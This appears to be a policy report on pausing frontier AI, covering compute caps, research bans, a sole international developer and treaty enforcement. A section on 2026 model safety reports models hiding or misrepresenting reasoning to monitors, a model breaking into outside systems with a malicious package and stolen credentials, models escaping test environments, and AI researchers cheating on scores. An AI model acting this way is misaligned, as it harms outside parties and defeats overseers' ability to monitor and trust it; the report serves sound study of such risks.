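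Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale of ability. Its most direct method gave a central estimate of about tenfold a year, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averaged them. Its overall forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

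The table shows how these rates would affect a 10²⁴ FLOP cap if nothing slowed them. MIRI set the cap below the level it expects to be dangerous, so the last column uses 10²⁷ FLOP as an illustrative figure for the compute a dangerous model would need today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Cap needed after five years to hold ability constant | Time until 10²² FLOP does what 10²⁴ does today | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 10²⁷ does today |
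|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3 × 10²² | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | MIRI's draft | 4 × 10²¹ | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10¹⁹ | 2 years | 3 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's later forecast | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

The five-year figures in the bottom rows are hard to believe. One H100 performs 10¹⁹ operations in about seven hours at the speed used earlier, and it seems unlikely that anyone could train a useful general model that quickly on one chip by 2031. The fast rates come from a short period when companies were spending enormous sums on research, and those rates may not last.

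A cap might also slow the decline by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured improvement between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If developers could not keep scaling up training, they would stop getting gains of this kind. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³.

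Epoch AI also thinks that much of the recent progress comes from better data, which a compute cap does little to stop. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the computing. Under MIRI's treaty people could still use existing frontier models, so a developer could try to copy their abilities into a model small enough to be legal. This could spread the best existing model's abilities to people with very few chips, though it would not take anyone past that model. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated data developers may train on, but inspectors do not yet have a reliable way to check.

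### When AI does the research

AI systems that help with AI research could speed up the decline. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate when this would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model ability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The figure has been around 9% since companies introduced coding agents. So the process was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, but the figure has been rising, and the estimate is rough.

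Another sign comes from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that its contributors completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. According to a report by Phil Trammell listed on the same page, however, even millions of automated researchers might be slowed by the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results. A shortage of computing for experiments could also slow them, although *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that they might learn to get more out of small experiments.

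A halt would interrupt this feedback because nobody could legally use the results to train a stronger model. But anyone who broke the research ban could still use existing models as assistants.

### Slowing the decline by restricting research

MIRI would address the weakening cap by banning research on more efficient training methods. Scher expects the ban to work mostly by changing what people are willing to do, since most scientists and investors obey the law and penalties might include prison. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though this depends on how seriously people take the enforcement.

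How much time this would buy depends on how strongly progress depends on effort. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to 10% would stretch the 4.2 years in the table to 42 years at the threefold rate, and the 2 years to 20 at the tenfold rate. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing most of them might cost less than that. The standard model that Cunningham and colleagues start from allows for this by making the rate of new discoveries proportional to

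(number of researchers)^λ,

where λ is below 1 if there is duplication. With λ = 0.5, chosen here only as an example, a tenth of the researchers would still make about a third of the progress. The 42 years would shrink to 13, and the 20 years to about 6.

To make the same margin last eighty years, governments would have to cut progress to about 5% of the threefold rate, or 2.5% of the tenfold rate. That is near the middle of Scher's range even if progress slows in proportion to effort, so the longest halts MIRI has in mind would need a very effective research ban. They would also need some luck, because one discovery as important as the transformer, which cut the computing needed about sevenfold, would use up more than 40% of the margin at once.

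The ban would be hard to enforce because people can develop many new methods on a few chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher called checking compliance with the ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft's list of approved methods would at least stop people from using secretly discovered methods on large monitored clusters.

A ban on AI research might also be illegal in some countries. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated free speech. A ban on AI research would affect many more people, most of whom work for private companies.

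The ban would put some AI researchers out of work. Governments could soften this with a programme like the international centre that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The ban might also slow the safety research that is supposed to end the halt. Work on making models follow instructions, for example, can make them both safer and more capable. Banning such work would delay the day when anyone could safely lift the cap, but if officials allowed it, some of the results would weaken the cap.

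### Who decides that it is safe

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to raise the limits, which should help prevent them from being lifted too early. But both would also have to agree to any lasting reduction, because the Technical Body's emergency changes lapse after 30 days. If the two governments disagreed, the cap would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP while better methods produced increasingly capable models from runs of that size. A deadlock would therefore make the treaty gradually less restrictive, without anyone having decided that this was safe.

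Finke instead proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and governments would have to approve them. If governments could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, compared with a year under MIRI's draft. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long.

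Unlike MIRI's draft, a deadline forces governments to plan for the end of a ban. But any government that wants the ban to end can then simply wait. Developers could spend the five years preparing for the day the limits disappeared, and would then make a sudden jump. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would by then match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, even before anyone raised the limit.

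Governments could ask a council of scientists to judge the danger. Finke suggests asking, for example, how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. The answers would depend on judgement, and a government might care more about unemployment or military rivals than the scientists did. A narrower question, such as whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems, would be easier to answer, but solving those problems might not make AI safe.

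People could also manipulate any condition for lifting the limits. Companies that would profit from lifting them would try to satisfy the condition's wording, whether or not the danger had passed. If the condition were a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Finke rates progress in safety and preparedness as the most accurate guide to the danger, but there is little precedent for such conditions in treaties. A fixed date has plenty of precedent and is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to the danger.

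If governments lifted the limits too early, someone could build an uncontrollable superintelligence, and governments might not get a second chance.Keeping the limits too long would mean losing lives that better medicine might have saved, but a later government could still lift them. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, this difference is a good reason to err on the side of waiting.

But waiting too long has its own risks. The monitoring could become a permanent tool of political control, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in under a halt as medium, while they rate their other three risks as low. People might also stop supporting a ban they expected never to end. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Leaders who waited until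 the cap was nearly useless would have to make that choice in a hurry.

### Signs of a way out

Governments could measure how fast the cap was weakening. MIRI's draft has the Technical Body test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If models trained with the same amount of compute hardly improved from year to year, the research ban would be working, at least among developers who obey the law. If this year's 10²³ FLOP models matched last year's 10²⁴ FLOP models, the compute needed to reach a given capability would be falling tenfold a year, and the cap might remain effective for only a few more years.

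Researchers could also test whether safety methods carry over to more capable systems. They could develop a method on small models, publish a prediction of how well it would control a much larger one, and then try it on pre-treaty frontier models. This would require no new frontier training. Repeated success would be the kind of record MIRI asks for, while repeated failure would be a strong reason not to lift the limits. However, a method that worked on every existing model might still fail on a superintelligence.

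Public attempts to break a system's safeguards would give another measure of progress. As safeguards improved, attackers who now need five days would need months, and eventually would not succeed at all. Finke also suggests surveying experts in the United States and China about which risks matter and which methods look promising. Finke expects contradictory answers today, so growing agreement between the two countries would be informative, especially if it included experts who had earlier opposed lifting the limits.

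The worst result would be if small models kept improving while safety methods kept failing on larger ones. Governments would then have to tighten the limits and the research ban before the cap stopped working, with no date for ending either.

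## How a sole developer could end the acute risk period

Supporters of a sole developer want it to use the time that a ban provides to build AI that makes the world less dependent on the ban. The plans by Hausenloy and colleagues, Forethought and Brundage differ in many details, but together they suggest this route:

1. Governments stop everyone else from building frontier systems.
2. Without close rivals, the body can take its time over each system.
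3. It builds systems that it can show to be safe, first at the level of existing AI and then gradually beyond it.
4. It uses them for safety research, for defences against dangerous AI, and for products such as new medicines, which it shares.
5. Other countries and companies have less reason to build their own frontier AI, and an illegal system can do less damage.

The acute risk period would end once the world could survive someone breaking the ban.

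The plans contain the least detail about the fifth step. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific discoveries to be MAGIC's first products. Brundage would eventually give countries remote access to the most capable systems and put weaker ones in secure data centres around the world. That would remove much of the commercial reason to build a rival, but it would do less to dissuade a government that wants AI for its armed forces. Brundage calls military uses one of the hardest parts of the plan.

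Defences are uncertain too. MIRI's researchers think some attacks may continue to take far fewer resources than defending against them, even with better AI. The body's systems could also help inspectors, for example through surveillance that detects secret chip production while protecting people's privacy, as Brundage suggests. This would help the ban last longer but would not remove the need for it. Using the body's lead to force others to comply would be a different and more dangerous plan.

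### Matching existing AI first

MAGIC would have to build a "provably safe" system as capable as existing AI, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, before building anything more capable. If MAGIC could not prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

A mistake at the first stage should do less harm than a later one, because the world already has systems that capable. But AI systems have advanced a long way since 2023. An Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. If governments founded MAGIC today, it could try to match systems like that, which would be much harder to prove safe than GPT-4, or it could start at the level of GPT-4 and offer its members less than they can already buy.

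Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify what would count as proof. If they mean a mathematical proof, MAGIC might never finish the first stage. If strong evidence is enough, a person or committee has to decide how strong it must be, and the strictness of the rule depends on their judgment.

### What a pause of a few months could buy

Forethought wants at least a short monopoly, partly so that the developer can slow down during an intelligence explosion, when each new AI system quickly helps build a better one. It thinks the developer would gain a great deal even from pauses of only a few months.

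Some arithmetic shows why. Forethought's example of an explosion is a 100,000-fold gain in the efficiency of algorithms within a year. At Epoch AI's best guess for the current rate, tenfold a year, the same gain would take five years. A three-month pause during the explosion would therefore put off as much progress as 15 months bring now. A developer that did not pause would double its effective compute about every

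365 × log₁₀(2) ÷ 5 ≈ 22 days.

If the developer tested its systems after each doubling, its evaluators would have about three weeks for each round of tests.

A company with close rivals could hardly stop without falling far behind, because at that speed a rival's algorithms would become about 18 times as efficient in three months.

The value of a pause also depends on how much researchers can do with it. Anthropic suggests that thousands of AI systems working in parallel could in principle do months of human safety research in hours, at least on well-defined problems. Three months is therefore a long time if most of the important problems are well defined, but it may not be enough to solve anything difficult if they depend on human judgement.

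The developer can't pause indefinitely either, because better algorithms would steadily weaken the ban on everyone else, just as they would weaken a verifier's cap.

### The alchemists

MIRI's researchers think the route fails at the third step because a joint laboratory would bring together experts who all lack the same knowledge. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares these experts to alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold even as an international team that agreed on the best plan.

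This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the main problem is that talent is scattered among companies, as Brundage partly does. It is less decisive against MAGIC, which would be required to stop if it could not prove its systems safe. People did eventually make tiny amounts of gold from other elements, after physicists had learned how atoms work. The main disagreement is about how researchers will get the missing knowledge. Supporters of MAGIC hope to learn it by building carefully. MIRI expects the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people might not survive a mistake, which would rule out learning by trial and error.

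A sole developer also makes sense only if some systems are safe when a careful developer builds them but dangerous when a careless one does, and nobody knows how many such systems there are. If anyone could build a system safely, there would be no reason to forbid it to others, and if nobody knows how to control it, the body's good intentions won't make it safe.

### Officials who have to keep refusing

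Even a laboratory that was free to stop might not do so, because its head might face thousands of research proposals over several decades and the pressure to approve them that MIRI's researchers warn about.

In both examples that MIRI's researchers give, Chernobyl and Challenger, earlier delays added to the pressure. The Chernobyl operators had already attempted their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985. The fourth attempt was running late, and the operators expected to lose their jobs if they did not complete it. NASA had put off the launch of the space shuttle Challenger four times. The first delay came a month earlier because of another mission, and the other three came in quick succession just before the launch. The researchers conclude, half seriously, that three delays seem to be the human limit, though they admit that they know less about institutions than about AI.

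The number of decisions is a bigger problem than either example suggests. Suppose an official wrongly approves only 1 in 100 dangerous proposals. The chance of refusing 1,000 of them in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000.

### Stop rules and outside reviewers

The usual reply is to make refusal the default. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes checkpoints before and after a model's main training, before staff use the model internally, and before it gets access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to show a board of outside experts that going ahead was safe. The project would not proceed without a supermajority in favour, so stopping it would not take unusual courage.

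If ordinary staff triggered an emergency pause, increasingly senior people would have to agree to extend it. The person who carries out pause orders would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

A board should make fewer mistakes than one official. Suppose it has seven members, five must agree, and each wrongly approves 1 in 100 dangerous proposals. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that the board would approve any of 1,000 dangerous proposals would be only about 1 in 500,000. The actual chance would be higher because all seven would see the same test results, and a test that missed a hidden flaw would mislead all of them. Outside review therefore protects much better against pressure than against ignorance, which is the alchemists' problem.

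Governments would also have to keep the rules in force. The paper notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A sole developer could not give that reason for lowering its safeguards, although it might find others. It would still have a conflict of interest, as any body does when it judges what it builds.

### One laboratory and one set of directors

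A sole developer is a single point of failure, because if it misunderstands its own systems, no competitor with different methods will notice. The network of coordinated laboratories that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest as an alternative would reduce this risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes giving each line of safety research its own team, and Brundage proposes having experts from the merging companies attack one another's systems.

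These measures would preserve some variety, but laboratories under one management would probably share training methods. Rivals also currently learn from each other's accidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in 2026, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and ran its own models in it. None of its ordinary models carried out the attack, but one deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests rewarding cheating during training makes such attacks more likely. A single developer could run the same experiment, but it would have fewer independent accidents to learn from.

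The people who direct the body could also become extremely powerful. Forethought lists this concentration of power among its main worries about an international project, and would address it with the supermajority rule for major decisions, such as deploying a model. Brundage wants to keep the technology in one project but spread control over it. The public would have input on how the AI should behave, and riskier decisions would need wider agreement. People chosen at random might make some of these decisions. Brundage also warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the official one.

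A vote on deployment helps only if it covers use inside the laboratory. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and generating data but that the company has no plans to release. The directors of a sole developer could likewise get most of their power from a model they never released, so the checkpoint before internal use is at least as important as any vote on release.

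### How safe the strongest models are in 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The article gives no test results, but in their quoted replies the companies did not dispute the account, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

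Anthropic's published assessment describes four incidents in which a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it had no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and it did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

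Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness. The company found no sign that any of the models tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the task.

Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as unreal. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed it.

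The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. A developer that paused for three months after that test and relied on the same checks would have moved on to its next model without knowing about the problem.

The British government's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in a test that deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Other companies have had the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests, two of them by an OpenAI model, and reports that Meta's models had also escaped their test environments.

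Newer Claude models did better when Anthropic recreated these situations in simulations.

| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a copy of the Mythos 5 incident | About 80% | About 30% | About 30% |
| Attempt to escape the test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Average score for biased reasoning (1 is best, 10 is worst) | About 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

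This is encouraging for a developer with time, because it suggests that further training can greatly reduce a known problem. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results show about real-world behaviour.

### AI systems that do safety research

A sole developer would probably use AI for much of its safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with feedback from a weaker one. The weak model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and achieved 23% of the possible improvement. After five more days, the copies of Claude achieved 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

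Their best method also worked on new mathematics problems, achieving 94%, but less well on coding, at 47%. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full production system.

A second experiment, from August, went better at that scale. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct alignment failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between that model and a perfect score on the safety tests. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of it for the released version. So a weaker model can sometimes help align a stronger one, and a developer increasing capability in small steps would need to repeat this many times.

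Some of the AI researchers cheated. In August, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). In the earlier experiment, one copy of Claude found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak model. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. It warns that future models may produce results that people cannot easily check.

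Both experiments also gave the AI a score to improve. Using a score works for failures researchers already know how to measure, but Anthropic was not closely tracking biased reasoning until it investigated the incidents. Thousands of AI researchers could have raised every existing safety score without finding that problem.

### What a developer without rivals could do differently

Competition explains some of what went wrong. According to Fortune (2026), Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A company that refuses work can also achieve little if a competitor will do it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic over safety, and that OpenAI announced its own deal with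 the department hours later. The department could not have turned to a competitor if there had been only one developer.

Companies can slow down without a monopoly, but each decides for itself whether to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A sole developer could apply one standard to all frontier work.

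It could also cut its test systems off from the internet, as MAGIC would. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Isolation would not make the models safer, though, and the plan only works if the body eventually uses them on real problems.

More time would help with testing and correcting known failures, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to find a reliable way to align AI. Marks said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If that is still true when the body is ready to build AI smarter than people, the extra time will not have solved alignment.

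### A safety case that outsiders accept

The best evidence for a sole developer would be a safety case that independent experts accepted. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause.

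Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an early version of such an argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. These estimates of likelihood fall far short of the proof that MAGIC would require. The first claim will also get harder to make as models become more capable. Anthropic itself lists the possibilities that abilities will change suddenly with scale and that models notice tests more often than it thinks.

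Outside reviewers have had limited access to the evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. METR had much more access for its later work on AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

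Readers cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. A sole developer would have no lawful competitors, so it could show reviewers' evidence to more people, although it would still have to keep some of it from illegal projects.

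A fair test would start with a system about as capable as today's best. MAGIC would write a safety case for it and state in advance which results would disprove that case. Outside experts, including some who favour a halt, would get full access to the model. MAGIC would also train several models with hidden dangerous tendencies to see how many the experts could find. If they found nearly all of them and accepted the safety case, MAGIC could reasonably claim to have completed its first stage, though it would have to repeat the exercise for each more capable system. If the experts were still unconvinced after several years, MAGIC's own rule would require it to remain halted. Governments would then be enforcing a halt while paying for a laboratory that could not build anything new.

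## Enforcement by states or by the body's own capability lead

An international body would have no army, so if its inspectors found a forbidden data centre and the owner refused to switch it off, they could only report it. MIRI's draft treaty leaves enforcement to member states, which could go as far as bombing the site. A sole developer might also be able to enforce limits itself by using its capability lead, the gap between its own AI systems and the best ones outside. With a large enough lead, it might find hidden projects, make them pointless by offering something better, or hack into them and shut them down.

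Technical studies of verification often stop short of enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis when inspectors detect a violation and leave open what response would deter the next one.

### From a question to an air strike

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation and informs the Council. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, allows ten days for an answer.

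If the answer is unsatisfactory, the country that complained can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Article XII defines these actions, which include hacking to sabotage AI development, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. A member may take them if it has "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty or is about to start. The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so evidence of one such run would apparently be enough. Except in emergencies, the member must first try milder measures, such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

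The draft also limits how members may use force. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must spare civilians where practical. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government, and it must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is over. Other members promise not to treat an attack that follows these rules as aggression and not to retaliate. The Council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise a country that broke the rules.

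Most comparable treaties leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because their treaty depends on deterrence, and because written limits should make the power to use force harder to abuse. MIRI adds that governments afraid of superintelligence might attack each other's projects anyway, and that the treaty's inspections and dispute procedure give them other options to try first.

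### When the violator has a veto

The United States and China could each veto not only inspections but also a finding that it had broken the rules or a call for sanctions against it. Baruch wanted to prevent this in 1946, when he demanded penalties that no country could veto.

But a member does not need the Council's permission to act under Article XII, so China could not veto an American strike on a Chinese data centre. The United States could apparently block any finding that the strike had been disproportionate, since that finding would need consensus too. The procedure therefore gives the two strongest members about a week for questions and answers, after which each does what it thinks it can do without serious consequences.

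Scher and colleagues' precedents for using force involve weaker countries. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A 1998 bombing campaign aimed to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, kept its programme despite UN sanctions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

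Finke expects that under an ordinary treaty, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Reputation matters most to a country that needs to trade, and Finke is unsure how much a country with advanced AI would still need to trade.

A country could also break the rules openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty leaves a short breakout time, meaning the time such a country would need to build a forbidden system. The draft leaves AI chips in place, so a government that expelled the inspectors from a legal site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in seven hours. A dangerous model would probably take longer, because the limit includes a safety margin, but nobody knows how much longer. If governments instead scrapped the world's AI chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

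### Withholding chips

Export controls are a less violent way to enforce the rules. MIRI's draft applies them mainly to countries outside the treaty, which could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

Belfield would make cutting off chip exports the main penalty. The Secure Chips Agreement copies a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards. A country that lost its supply by failing the AI agency's checks could buy chips again once it complied. Only a few governments would have to cooperate, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The rule would not affect most of the electronics trade, since the chips it covers make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

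The penalty works only if chips keep improving. Each generation now falls behind within months or years, which makes chips hard to stockpile, so a company that cannot buy the next generation can no longer compete. MIRI's draft bans research into more efficient AI chips, and if that ban worked, a violator's old chips would remain competitive for much longer. Export controls are therefore a stronger threat where frontier development continues under licence than where it is halted.

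Export controls on chips are also slow to work. A country that loses its supply still has the chips it already owns, and can finish a training run long before the shortage affects it. Belfield acknowledges that controls encourage smuggling, training methods that need less compute, and the growth of rival chip industries. When Belfield wrote in 2024, American controls already denied China the most advanced chips, so the threat of further controls had little force. The agreement would offer China a way to regain access to those chips, which might be a better incentive than the threat of losing supply.

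Governments could get faster results by building the controls into the chips. One way is to use mutual kill switches, which MIRI's draft leaves out. Scher and colleagues also mention a licensing system, under which every new chip would stop working unless several governments kept renewing its licence.

Licences work better than kill switches against secret projects. A kill switch works only if its signal reaches the chip, and the owner of a hidden site can cut the connection. A licensed chip stops working when its licence is not renewed, so smugglers could not use it for long unless they defeated the lock. Neither method affects chips that a country makes for itself without the lock. Finke considers such shared control a much better basis for a treaty than reputation, but does not assume that governments will have it.

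### How a sole developer would get ahead

Forethought wants Intelsat for AGI to use its three- or tenfold larger training runs to get "decisively ahead", so that it can slow down at dangerous moments.

How long it could slow down depends on how fast competitors' algorithms improve. Suppose the project and a rival have equally good algorithms, but the project's largest run uses ten times as much compute, and the project then stops. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, the rival would catch up in a year without buying another chip. If the project had only three times as much compute, the rival would catch up in

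log₁₀(3) ≈ 0.48 years,

or a little under six months. For comparison, Finke puts the present American lead over China at about seven months.

These times would shrink in an intelligence explosion. If the rival's algorithms became 100,000 times as efficient in a year, as in Forethought's example, a tenfold lead would last about ten weeks and a threefold lead about five. The project would therefore have the least time to pause just when pausing was most important, unless it could prevent the rival from having an intelligence explosion too.

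Forethought would use trade to discourage rivals. A country in good standing could trade in products that AI had helped to develop, and would receive its part of the profits and a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". Only full members could buy chips at least as good as the H100. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Customs officials and courts in the member countries would have to carry out this exclusion, so a sole developer would still rely on states. Its capability lead would make exclusion a heavier penalty. Being unable to buy slightly better chatbots is a small loss, but if the developer's AI were designing most new medicines and machines, few countries could easily do without it. The penalty would probably be weakest early on, before the developer had much to offer.

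### Buying time or giving orders

A developer that uses its lead to gain time stays ahead of its rivals but does not otherwise interfere with them. Forethought and Brundage both want a lead for this purpose, and Forethought's promise to respect the sovereignty of countries in good standing is consistent with that use.

A developer could instead use its lead to coerce other countries, for example by threatening to disable a country's data centres or weapons unless that country closed its laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a proposal of this type from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They say its aim was a strategic monopoly, meaning dominance that no rival could resist. They oppose the idea because they think China would not wait passively for it to succeed.

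The same systems could serve either purpose, so a promise to use them only for buying time is hard to believe. Anthropic's models have already broken into outside companies' systems by accident, so an AI developer that wanted to attack a rival's data centre would have existing capabilities to build on. Forethought's own penalties also put pressure on countries, though much less than hacking would. A country that was promised nothing about its sovereignty because it was not in good standing would have good reason to expect harsher treatment than those penalties.

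### Who could stop the body

A verifier without frontier AI could not threaten anyone by itself. But a member could use a weak accusation as an excuse for an attack, and the other members' power would be the main restraint. A sole developer with a large lead might be able to resist all of its members, or one member might seize it and use it against the rest.

Forethought's kill switches and split weights are meant to protect the other founders if the United States takes over the project's data centres after the project has built AGI.

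If the other founders used the switches quickly, American officials would control buildings full of disabled chips. The switches would not affect copies of the model the Americans already had elsewhere, and engineers with unlimited access to the chips might eventually get them working again.

Decrypting the stored weights would take six of the nine founders, so the United States could seize every file on its territory and still be unable to read the model. But the weights would be readable in the memory of any chips running the model, and whoever seized the building might copy them from there. The allies would have to use the kill switches before that happened, perhaps within minutes.

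These measures would at best deny the United States the existing model. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, and American companies would probably have trained its models, so the US government might be able to train another one. Doing so would take time, which the allies could use to prepare a response.

Both protections also apply only to founders, so China would have no kill switch and no part of the weights. If six founders agreed to use the project's AI to coerce an outsider, they could decrypt the weights, and the outsider would depend on the other three to use the kill switches. If all nine agreed, neither protection would stop them.

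### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival governments will restrain one another without an international body. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. No government would try to gain a decisive lead in AI, they argue, because it would expect others to sabotage its project. Other countries would do so because they would be in danger whether the project succeeded or the government lost control of what it built.

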